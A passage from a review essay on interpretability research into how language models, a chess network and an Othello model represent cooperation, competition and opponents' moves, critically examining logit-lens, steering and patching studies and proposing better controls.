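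The framework uses only behaviour, but its designs also supply prompt pairs for patching. Two prompts could describe the same payoffs and partner but differ in whether the choice is public or private. Patching between them would point to components that carry the reputational incentive. If removing those components eliminated the effect of publicity but left generosity in private unchanged, the model would have at least partly separate mechanisms for the two. Researchers outside the companies could try this test on GLM 5.3, but not on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.1, whose internal activations they can't access.

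## What has been located in language models that choose whether to cooperate?

Most evidence about cooperation inside language models comes from open models such as Llama and Qwen, because anyone can read and change their activations. In an April 2026 preprint, since revised, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Each model played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompt described the model as a rational agent whose goal was to maximise its own payoff over many rounds. The model answered with only the name of an action in direct mode, and reasoned in writing first in chain-of-thought mode.

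They measured play by its distance from the Nash equilibrium. If the two players cooperate in shares a and b of the rounds, the Nash distance in this game is

d = √(2a² + 2b²)

The distance is 0 when both players always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. In direct mode, the three larger models had a distance of 2.00 in every run. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.04, which means it cooperated in about one in 50 rounds.

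Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat constant cooperation as a failure and look for the mechanism that overrides equilibrium play. That framing is debatable. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, but the models played many rounds, and the prompt didn't say when the game would end. If a partner would answer one defection by defecting forever, cooperating earns 3 points every round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in each later round. Cooperation then earns more on average if the chance of another round is above one half. The larger models may have had a reasonable policy for a repeated game, though one can still ask what inside them produces it.

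### Reading the answer at each layer

The main tool in the study is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats each intermediate layer as if it were the last. The researcher takes the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ and applies the rescaling and the output matrix W that the model normally applies only at the end:

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect" and converted them into two probabilities that add up to 1. At the last layer, these probabilities match the model's actual output for the two words.

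Lekeas and Stamatopoulos averaged the results over 50 prompts with invented histories in which both players had defected in every one of the past 5 to 24 rounds. In Llama-3-8B, the readout favoured "Defect" up to layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at layer 31, the last layer. They call the late rise a cooperative override and the final drop a correction. They attribute the model's defection to this correction.

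The rise also appeared in Llama-3-8B before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It reached about 0.99 in that version, and no correction followed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency exists before instruction tuning, which restrains it. They suggest, but have not tested, that the model learns the tendency from text written by people. The comparison used only one pair of models and an earlier set of prompts. With those prompts, the tuned model peaked at about 0.80 instead of 0.952, so the exact heights depend on the prompts.

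The lens reads the stream without changing it, so it can't show that the late rise influences the choice. Keeping just two words can also make an unimportant preference look decisive. Suppose the scores at some layer are 3 for "Cooperate", 0 for "Defect" and 10 for a third word. The probability of "Cooperate" is 95% if only the first two words are counted, but below 0.1% if all words are.

Something like this may have happened here. The prompts asked the model to think step by step before naming an action, and they lacked the formatting that marks a user's message in normal use. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the model continue some of these prompts for eight tokens, it produced phrases such as "Please respond with your answer", and none of the continuations they print names an action. The readout therefore compares two words the model was not about to write. They acknowledge that their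 claims are about this readout, not freely generated text.

The drop in the last layer may not be specific to cooperation either. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of whichever answer is leading. If "Cooperate" leads at layer 30, the same effect would lower its score, as it would for "Paris" in a question about France. Running the lens on factual questions would show whether a drop of this size is usual for the model.

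Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also applied the lens to two of the larger models. They report that ranking the models by their final readouts gives the same order as ranking them by how much they cooperate in chain-of-thought mode.

| Model | Highest P(Cooperate) | Final P(Cooperate) | Nash distance, chain of thought | Nash distance, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.952 | 0.393 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
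| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 | 0.589 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.970 | 0.821 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

This claim depends on Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mistakenly describing the 70B model's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation. By their own definition, it means equilibrium play, which is mutual defection, and they describe it correctly elsewhere in the paper. The model with the highest final readout therefore cooperated least after reasoning, and the rank correlation between the readouts and cooperation is −0.5 instead of +1. The latest revision corrects several other errors but not this one. With only three models, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

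Direct mode is arguably the better comparison, since the lens reads the model before it has done any reasoning. The readouts match behaviour somewhat better in this mode, as the two models above 0.5 always cooperate and the one below 0.5 almost never does. But the size of the correction explains little. In logit differences, the drop from peak to output is about 3.4 for Llama-3-8B, 3.1 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.0 for Llama-3-70B. Qwen corrects almost as strongly as Llama-3-8B but still cooperates in every round.

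### Five heads and one direction

To find out which components produce the override, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ranked the attention heads of Llama-3-8B by how much they attend to the opponent's past moves, and zeroed the outputs of the top five. Zeroing a single head changed the probability of "Cooperate" by at most 0.072, and zeroing all five changed it by 0.041. To check that the intervention worked, they zeroed all 32 heads of layer 10, which changed the probability by 0.220.

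That check was necessary because a programming error in an earlier version of the study kept the ablation from taking effect, so the published results were seven copies of the unmodified value. Readers would have taken the identical results as evidence that no single head matters.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the override is spread across the network, though they limit the claim to the heads they tested. Even that limited claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because they tested only five of the model's 1,024 heads and the comparison with layer 10 is uneven. The five heads moved the readout by about 0.008 per head, compared with about 0.007 per head for layer 10, so on this rough measure they were no weaker than an average head in that layer. The five heads attend to the opponent's record, but heads that attend to the list of actions would have been more natural candidates,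 because the override depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", as the label tests below show. The study doesn't report removing any MLP, or any part of layer 31, where the correction happens.

Intervening on a direction had much larger effects. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos computed a direction once, at layer 22, as the difference between average activations on two kinds of prompts, and reused it throughout. Without intervention, the probability of "Cooperate" was 0.393. Steering at three layers with a strength of −5 lowered it to 0.005, and +15 raised it to 0.974. By +10, however, the text had visibly degraded, and at ±20 it collapsed into repetition.

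Clamping gave cleaner results. It fixed the component of the residual stream along the direction at each of 20 values between −30 and +30, only at layer 22 and only at the last position. Changing this one number was enough to raise the probability of "Cooperate" from 0.000 to 0.925, with an increase at every step, and the text remained fluent.

The control experiments make it much less clear what that number represents. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts and got nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.978 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). But all three were almost exactly at right angles to the saved direction, with cosines no larger than 0.016 in absolute value. The new directions agree too closely for chance differences between samples to explain this. The saved direction must come from different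 prompts or a different procedure, and someone who follows the published method now will find a different direction.

In the new sets, the two prompts in each pair differ in what the opponent did in past rounds, so a direction computed from them may reflect the opponent's record more than the model's decision. The table shows what happened when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos clamped each direction, including three random ones.

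| Direction | P(Cooperate) at −30 | P(Cooperate) at +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| New, sample 1 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| New, sample 2 | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| New, sample 3 | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random 1 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random 2 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random 3 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The new directions fail as controls for cooperation, but they do affect the model's choices. Most of these clamps pushed it strongly towards "Defect", whether their sign was positive or negative. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mistakenly call the new directions nearly inert and take this as proof that the saved one is special.

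The random directions are a bigger problem. One of them moved the readout from 0.858 to 0.038, a range of 0.82 compared with 0.925 for the saved direction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos dismiss these effects because their signs are inconsistent, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. Reversing this one would move the readout from 0.038 at −30 to 0.858 at +30. They report only the two end points, so the values in between may jump around, whereas the saved direction's rise steadily. Still, the results suggest that ±30 is a large disturbance at this layer in almost any direction, and the paper doesn't report the range of values the component takes in ordinary runs. With three random directions, the chance comparison described earlier can't give a p-value below 0.25, but testing a few hundred would settle the matter and take little compute.

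Steering with the saved direction also has odd effects in other games. In the study's version of the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag get 4 each, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Steering in the "cooperative" direction made the model choose Hare more often, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between steering strength and the probability of choosing Stag. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this as successful transfer because the result shows, correctly, that the direction does more than encode the word "Defect". But hunting hare is the uncooperative choice, so the result is also evidence against the idea that the direction represents cooperation.

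In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different venues, only very strong steering had an effect, and it favoured the second player's venue. In Matching Pennies, a purely competitive game, steering did not reliably control the model's choices. One possible explanation is that the direction discourages the model from repeating the action that fills its history, which was "Defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma prompts. Repeating the experiment with histories full of mutual cooperation would test this explanation. If it is right, the same steering should then make the model defect.

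### Words, payoffs and partners

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have stronger evidence about what in the prompt triggers cooperation. They changed the description of the Prisoner's Dilemma step by step and recorded how often the first player cooperated in direct mode.

| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, naming the game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
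| Without the sentence stating the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Presented as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" as action names | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models cooperated constantly through every change except the last, which replaced the names of the two actions but left the incentives the same. In the lens results, the late rise likewise appeared in all four versions with the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and disappeared with "Circle" and "Square". This is the best-supported result in the study, because one change in the prompt altered both the behaviour and the internal pattern.

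A further test would swap the names, so that "Cooperate" denotes the action that exploits the partner. A model that responds only to the word should then choose that action, while one that also takes the payoffs into account should be less likely to do so. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos don't report this test.

The row for Llama-3-8B also raises a difficulty for the explanation based on the correction. When the prompt no longer named the game, this model went from almost never cooperating to cooperating in about half of the rounds, or in all of them when it always picked its most likely word. Its lens curve barely changed, and the final readouts stayed between 0.359 and 0.393. So the supposed cause of defection was still there when the model cooperated. The comparison isn't exact, because the games and the lens used different prompts and the lens prompts all contained a history of defection, but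 it is a reason to doubt that the curve describes what decides the model's moves in play.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 games with random payoffs and the neutral names. They class six of these games as social dilemmas, and in those six the three larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds. They report that no model became locked into cooperation, although Llama-3-8B cooperated in 95% of rounds in one game.

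These low rates are harder to interpret than the results of the test with neutral names, because the payoffs changed too. In one of the six games, mutual cooperation gives the players 7 points in total, while one player exploiting the other gives 8. A model that maximised the joint payoff would not prefer mutual cooperation there. The lens curves in neutral games also depended on which name came first in the list, regardless of the payoffs, so it is risky to infer much about strategy from the shape of such a curve. "Cooperate" comes before "Defect" in the original prompt, and reversing the order would be an easy control.

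The results from the random games contradict one of the paper's main conclusions, that the models are able to play the equilibrium but a mechanism triggered by words suppresses it. If that were right, the models should play the equilibrium once the words are removed. With the words replaced by "Circle" and "Square" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the larger models cooperated about a third to half of the time, far from the equilibrium. Across the 48 random games, Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42%, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. The words do cause the constant cooperation, but most of these models also seem to lack the competence for equilibrium play.

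Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had different models play each other, in all 12 ordered pairings. Pairs of large models cooperated in every round, but every pair that included Llama-3-8B ended up in mutual defection, with average distances of 0.07 to 0.09. By the formula above, neither player in those pairs cooperated in more than about three rounds out of 50.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe this as contagion, with a single defector destroying cooperation. The result shows that the larger models cooperate conditionally. A model that responded only to the word "Cooperate" would have kept cooperating with the defector. These models stopped within a few rounds, so some part of the network must carry information about the partner's moves to the decision. Ablating the heads that attend to the opponent's record would have been far more informative in a 70B model during such a game than in Llama-3-8B,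 which defects anyway. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made no interventions in the pairings. Each pairing had only two players, so the experiments don't test how defection would spread through a larger group.

The distance measure also hides competition. In Matching Pennies, the first player wins a point if both players show the same side of a coin, and the second wins it if they differ. When the models always picked their most likely word, both copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between heads and tails in step, and the first player won all 50 rounds. Each copy showed heads exactly half the time, so the Nash distance was 0.

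### Raising and lowering altruism

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos started from a game. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, started from a character trait. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that is meant to correspond to such a trait. To obtain one for altruism, they collected 50 moral dilemmas about matters like charity and helping colleagues. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each under five instructions to put others first and five to put itself first. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the answers for altruism, and they kept the pairs in which the ratings matched the instructions. If P_i and N_i are the average activations over the altruistic and selfish answer in pair i, and there are n pairs, the vector is

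x = (1/n) · sum of (P_i − N_i)

The dilemmas included none of the test games, so the vector can't just encode the labels of a particular payoff table. Sun and Zhang then added βx at layer 20 of 28 while the model played six games, most of them about dividing money. They chose that layer because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret.

In the Dictator Game, the model gave away an average of $15 of its $100 without steering and $55 with β = 3. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and almost never at β = 3, while "kind" went from never appearing to about once per answer. However, reaching $55 took strong steering, since β = 1 adds the whole average difference between altruistic and selfish answers and β = 3 adds three times that difference.

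Lowering the model's altruism worked badly. The model became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2. Below −2, it offered more money again in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the partner can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing.

The asymmetry may arise partly because a model that gives $15 can give at most $15 less, but up to $85 more. Sun and Zhang also found that answers without any instruction resembled those with selfish instructions, in their ratings and in their activations along the vector. They suggest that the default may already be selfish, or that selfishness may lie along another direction. Neither possibility explains why strong negative steering made the model more generous. That reversal may just be a sign of damage, since answers became less coherent as steering grew stronger in either direction.

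In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, steering at a strength of +5 raised the logit difference by about 0.5, while steering at −5 lowered it by about 4.9. Their direction was therefore roughly ten times as effective at reducing cooperation as at increasing it. These results count against the explanation they base on their override, which is that steering upwards amplifies an active process while steering downwards can only suppress it.

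Sun and Zhang compared what the model said with what it did, and the two often differed. In a game in which the model could compensate a partner for an earlier loss, the altruism rating tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the payment rose by only half. They tested a second vector, for forgiveness, in a Trust Game, where the model could invest money with a partner who had kept everything the last time. More steering made the model's answers sound more forgiving but reduced its investment, so the ratings alone would have suggested that the steering worked. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around $30.

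Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of others. These vectors shifted the model's predictions of how much its partner would give more than the vectors for its own altruism did. The distinction matters because either selfishness or doubt about the partner can reduce cooperation. Sun and Zhang didn't report whether the expectation vectors change the model's own moves. If a self-interested model expected more cooperation, it should switch to the stag in the Stag Hunt but keep defecting in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A vector that raised cooperation equally in both games would probably represent general friendliness rather than an expectation.

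The study has few controls. Sun and Zhang studied one model and one layer, used the same language model to rate both the training answers and the games, and report no comparison with random vectors. In the three games where they tracked amounts under altruism steering, being generous always meant naming a larger number. A vector that simply made the model name larger numbers would produce the same pattern. Asking how much the model keeps, instead of how much it gives, would separate the two explanations.

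Researchers have also used the Dictator Game to study how a player's identity affects giving. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Ji Ma's *Steering prosocial AI agents* (2026) used vectors for demographic attributes to change how much a model gave. This effect links generosity to what the model associates with groups of people, but it doesn't identify a direction for generosity itself, because a vector for age or gender could change the amount through several intermediate steps.

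### From a direction to a circuit

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos identified only a direction, a late rise in the lens curve and five heads that matter little. They call this a circuit, but "steering direction" would be the accurate name, because they don't show which components write to the direction before layer 22 or which ones read it afterwards. Without those components, there is no circuit to test for faithfulness, completeness or minimality.

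Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used activation patching to trace how steering vectors make a model refuse requests. They found that the vectors worked mainly through what attention heads copy, rather than where they attend. When they froze where every head attended during steering, performance fell by only 8.83% across three model families. Vectors computed in different ways also acted through functionally interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer.

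Those findings may not carry over to the clamping experiment. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos clamped only the last position, so the information later heads could copy from earlier positions stayed the same. The residual stream carries the clamped value to the output, so part of the change may have reached the answer directly. The rest must have come through the later MLPs at the last position or through the later heads there, which could have changed where they attended or copied altered information from the last position itself. Freezing the later MLPs and heads, separately and together, would show how much each route contributed.

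Steering and ablation also test different things about such a direction. Sun and Zhang raised giving from $15 to $55 by shifting activations along the altruism vector, which shows that the later layers can turn such a shift into more generous choices. Ablation could hardly have shown this, because the model gave little to begin with. But the steering result doesn't show whether the vector has any role in the $15 that the model gives without steering. To find out, they would have to remove the activation's component along the vector and see whether the $15 changes.

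Lekeas and Stamatopoulos come closer because they both steered and ablated, but they ablated heads rather than the direction they steered along. Clamping that direction at zero would be the matching ablation, but they don't discuss it as a test. Their sample outputs include a row marked c = 0 in which the probability of "Cooperate" is 0.389, compared with 0.376 without steering. If this row is a clamp at zero, removing the direction had almost no effect, and the model doesn't normally rely on it here. But the row is also labelled "None", so it may be a second run without intervention.

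Even without self-repair, ablation can miss a direction that the model could use but wasn't using on the prompts tested. A convincing study would remove and restore the same direction in the same model, then repeat both tests with neutral action names.

All the causal evidence on the override comes from Llama-3-8B, which defects in the original game, but the behaviour that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos set out to explain occurs in the three larger models. The same direction-finding procedure could be run on Llama-3-70B, which cooperates constantly. If projecting out the direction ended that cooperation with a cooperative partner and left the model's arithmetic intact, that would be much stronger evidence that the direction matters for cooperation.

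## What has been located in networks that play against an opponent?

Most causal studies of competitive play investigate skill at winning rather than a disposition to compete. In chess or poker, the rules and training already fix the goal, and researchers look for the components that help a network reach it.

### Future moves in a chess network

The most detailed experiments are on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so researchers can patch the activation of a single square.

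To find positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead, the researchers filtered 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line, using Leela and a much weaker chess network. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and the weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, the first move is White's knight to g6, the second is Black's forced pawn capture of the knight, and the third is White's rook to h4, which is checkmate.

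Each puzzle also needed a partner position for patching. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants by adding or removing one pawn, or by moving one other piece. A variant qualified if it met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10%.
- The weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. (The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).)
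- The position did not become clearly better for the player.

They chose whichever of these variants changed the weak network's output least. The two positions therefore differ in a detail that strongly affects Leela's output but barely affects that of a network that plays by simpler rules of thumb.

They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the late layers, the square where the first move ends mattered most, because the network computes the move's score partly from there. In the middle layers, the square where the third move ends had a large effect, although no piece arrives there until two moves later. Copying that square's activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce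 a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, seems to carry this information back to the square of the first move. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the entry that passes information from the third-move square to the first-move square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

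Jenner and colleagues also identified 78 heads that attend along the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land, so that these heads could not pass on what the rook would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. A probe could also read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

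The puzzles came from a filter for positions that require looking ahead, so these figures don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply ended on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. In the other puzzles, the effects were weaker and L12H12's single entry no longer stood out.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves end on the same square and extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. L12H12 mattered for these moves too, but mainly when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere. When the first three moves all ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another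 head in the same layer mattered more in lines that didn't. L12H12 looked like a general look-ahead mechanism in 2024, but these results suggest that it handles certain kinds of position.

Cruz also tested 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to compare alternative lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

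Neither study found a significant direct effect from patching the square of the opponent's reply, even though Cruz's probes could partly decode it. This is the most relevant gap for a study of competition, since one would expect the network to represent the opponent through the reply. But the method was unlikely to detect such a representation. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which even the weak network gave the reply a high probability. They also point out that suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move worse. A better test would use positions with a tempting move that only one reply refutes. If the network relies on a representation of that reply, erasing it should make the network play the tempting move.

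### Safe and aggressive play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, come closest to finding a disposition in Leela. They applied the logit lens to each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. The network was still looking ahead, because zeroing the same entry in L12H12 still lowered the log odds of the winning move. But the late layers gave more weight to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

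To test whether this preference causes the failures, they computed a direction that reduces the weight on the opponent's threats, using positions from general play rather than puzzles. Steering along it in layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than the average for 50 random directions. At the best steering strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

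This is good evidence that a preference for safety influences Leela's moves, and the random control is stronger than in most of the steering studies on cooperation. The result is weaker evidence that steering only recovers solutions the network had found and then overridden. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, which had no earlier solution to recover. Some of the gain must therefore come from making the network generally more aggressive on puzzles that often reward aggression.

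Safe and aggressive play are also both ways of trying to win. Steering Leela towards caution would not make it cooperate with its opponent.

### The board in Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. It learned to make legal moves, but not to win. A probe with one hidden layer could read from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and repeated the edit in each later layer because those layers still received information about the original board. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that are legal on the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations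 in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model encodes discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, and that adding vectors to the activations is enough to control its moves. These edits show that the board representation is a cause of the moves. But the representation isn't specific to competition, because a player would also need to tell its own discs from a partner's.

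### Beliefs about an opponent in language models

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, a preprint of May 2026 that Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu have since revised, tests whether language models act on what they have worked out about other players. It covers Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game:

- **Repeated matrix games:** The model chooses A or B against an opponent that plays each action with a fixed, hidden probability. The prompt contains the payoffs and the history of play.
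- **Generalized Kuhn Poker:** Three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The other players' cards are hidden.
- **The Chameleon:** Three players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each gives a one-word clue, then all four vote on who the chameleon is. The three have to recognise one another without giving the word away.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before the model chose its action, and they call what the probes decode "internal beliefs". They also asked the models directly about the five hidden quantities. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on four of them. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers compared activations with the model's word embeddings instead of training a probe.

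The decoded beliefs became less accurate as play went on. If the prompt describes two possible types of opponent, which play A with probability 0.28 and 0.63, then each time the opponent plays A, the log odds of the second type should rise by ln(0.63 / 0.28) = 0.81, whatever the round. In Llama, the decoded belief moved by about the right amount at first, but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct updates in the matrix games had fallen below half its initial value.

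To test whether the beliefs affect choices, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations, at a strength they had selected on 50 separate trials. In the matrix games, this pushed the model towards a different belief about how the opponent plays; in poker, towards believing that the opponent held a higher card; and in The Chameleon, towards a different secret word.

To find out what a model with that belief would do, they ran the same model in a game where the belief was true. In poker, for example, they compared the steered model's choices with its choices when the opponent really did hold a stronger card and bet accordingly. They measured the gap between the two sets of choices by total variation distance, which for two actions, A and B, is the difference in the probability of A. If the model plays A with probability 0.40 without steering and 0.80 when the belief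 is true, the distance is 0.40. Steering that raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.45 cuts the distance to 0.35.

Steering brought the choices closer to those in the true-belief game in about 70% of the matrix games. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss 20B was only about 50%, which the researchers treat as chance, and the results for The Chameleon were also at chance. They conclude that internal beliefs have a weak causal influence on actions. The Chameleon result adds little support for this conclusion, because the direction for the secret word had already decoded the word poorly.

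The figure of 70% is hard to interpret. It measures how often steering moved the choices in the right direction, not how far, so the shift from 0.40 to 0.45 above would count the same as a shift to 0.80. The right baseline may also not be 50%. The models strongly favoured the letter A, often giving it a probability above 0.9 when it was the better action. If a model plays A with probability 0.95 and the true-belief run gives 0.60, almost any moderate disturbance that lowers the model's probability of playing A counts as a success. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how often this happens.

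Conversely, another problem could make beliefs look less influential than they are. When the opponent really has a stronger card, the bets in the prompt also change, and the model may respond to those bets without using the direction that the probe found. Sobotka and colleagues similarly allow that the choice may depend on a richer representation, of which their direction is only one part. They also did not ablate the direction they steered.

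Their other main evidence does not rely on intervention. For each matrix game, they calculated the best response to the model's decoded belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. Llama's expected payoff was only 34.4% of the way from random play to optimal play. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Across the three models, these responses had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

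That last figure is less striking than it sounds because the comparison uses the model's probabilities, so a model that picks the better action with probability 0.9 is still counted as falling short. The researchers report that the conclusion holds when they use only the model's most likely action.

A bigger problem is that the missing payoff may have little to do with beliefs. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A there has failed to compare payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Reporting results separately for games with and without such a dominant action would show how much of the loss comes from unused beliefs.

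Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more than steering did, but didn't reliably improve their payoffs. The models therefore seem to have trouble turning a belief into a good choice even when the prompt states the belief. The problem may be smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, the gap between beliefs and play mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

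None of this is specific to competition. In the matrix games, the other player's payoffs had no fixed relation to the model's, so the players' interests sometimes clashed and sometimes coincided. In The Chameleon, a player has to model its allies as well as its opponent.

### The same component with the goal reversed

Researchers use the term "opponent model" for a network's representation of what another player will do, but a network needs one as much to cooperate as to compete. According to *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), earlier work has used opponent modelling in negotiations and cooperative tasks as well as in competitive games. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of two mice looking for a piece of cheese. In the cooperative version, both benefit if either finds it. A mouse that can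 predict where the other will search can look elsewhere if they are cooperating, or get there first if they are rivals.

A component that predicts the other player is therefore strategic, but not necessarily competitive. To separate the two, researchers could train one network on a cooperative and a competitive version of a small game, with an input indicating which version applies. Each player chooses A or B. In the cooperative version, both score if their choices match. In the competitive version, the network scores if the choices differ, and the other player scores if they match.

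In the example cooperative run, the network chooses A because it predicts that the other player will choose A. The table shows what should happen when researchers copy a component from another run into this one.

| Source run | If the component predicts the other player | If the component carries the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, other player expected to choose B | Choice changes to B | Choice stays at A |
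| Competitive, other player expected to choose A | Choice stays at A | Choice changes to B |

Both source runs are needed because a change from A to B in one of them could also come from copying a finished decision. A component that carries the finished decision would change the choice in both rows.

A double dissociation would be a further check. A component that predicts the other player should fail it, because the network needs that component in both versions of the game. Even a component that represents the goal might reflect self-interest rather than the aim of doing better than the other player, so it would also need testing in games where those two goals lead to different choices.

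The two versions must also require the same information about the other player. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) found that no single kind of information, such as an opponent's next action, represents its intentions well in every task. If a competitive task depends on the opponent's next move and a cooperative one on the partner's speed, a component could matter in only one of them without being competitive or cooperative itself. The matching game avoids this problem because both versions depend on the same prediction.

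A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests the same component in this way with the goal reversed, though there may be one in older work or in journals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) carries out part of such a test. It edits the beliefs and goals that a network attributes to another agent, then checks the network's new predictions against a simulation in which the agent has those beliefs and goals. But the network only observes the agent and has no goal of its own to reverse.

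Chess already has a cooperative type of problem, the helpmate, in which both sides work together to checkmate one of the kings. Researchers could train a network on both ordinary puzzles and helpmates, then ablate its look-ahead heads on each. Heads that trace a rook's moves would presumably matter for both, but a head that mattered only in ordinary puzzles, where the other side resists, would be a candidate for a competitive component.

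## Does an effect on one decision survive reasoning and repeated play?

Most of the interventions on language models described so far changed a single decision without changing the history in the prompt. In repeated play, the partner responds to the changed action, and both moves enter the prompt for the next round. An intervention can therefore flip one action without changing the interaction much, or end cooperation even though it barely affects any single action.

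An open-loop measurement changes one decision and holds the history fixed, while a closed-loop measurement lets the changed decision affect later rounds. Self-driving car researchers use both kinds of test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) suggests that small deviations with no consequences in a four-second open-loop test can build up into failures on a route of several minutes.

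### One forced defection over three rounds

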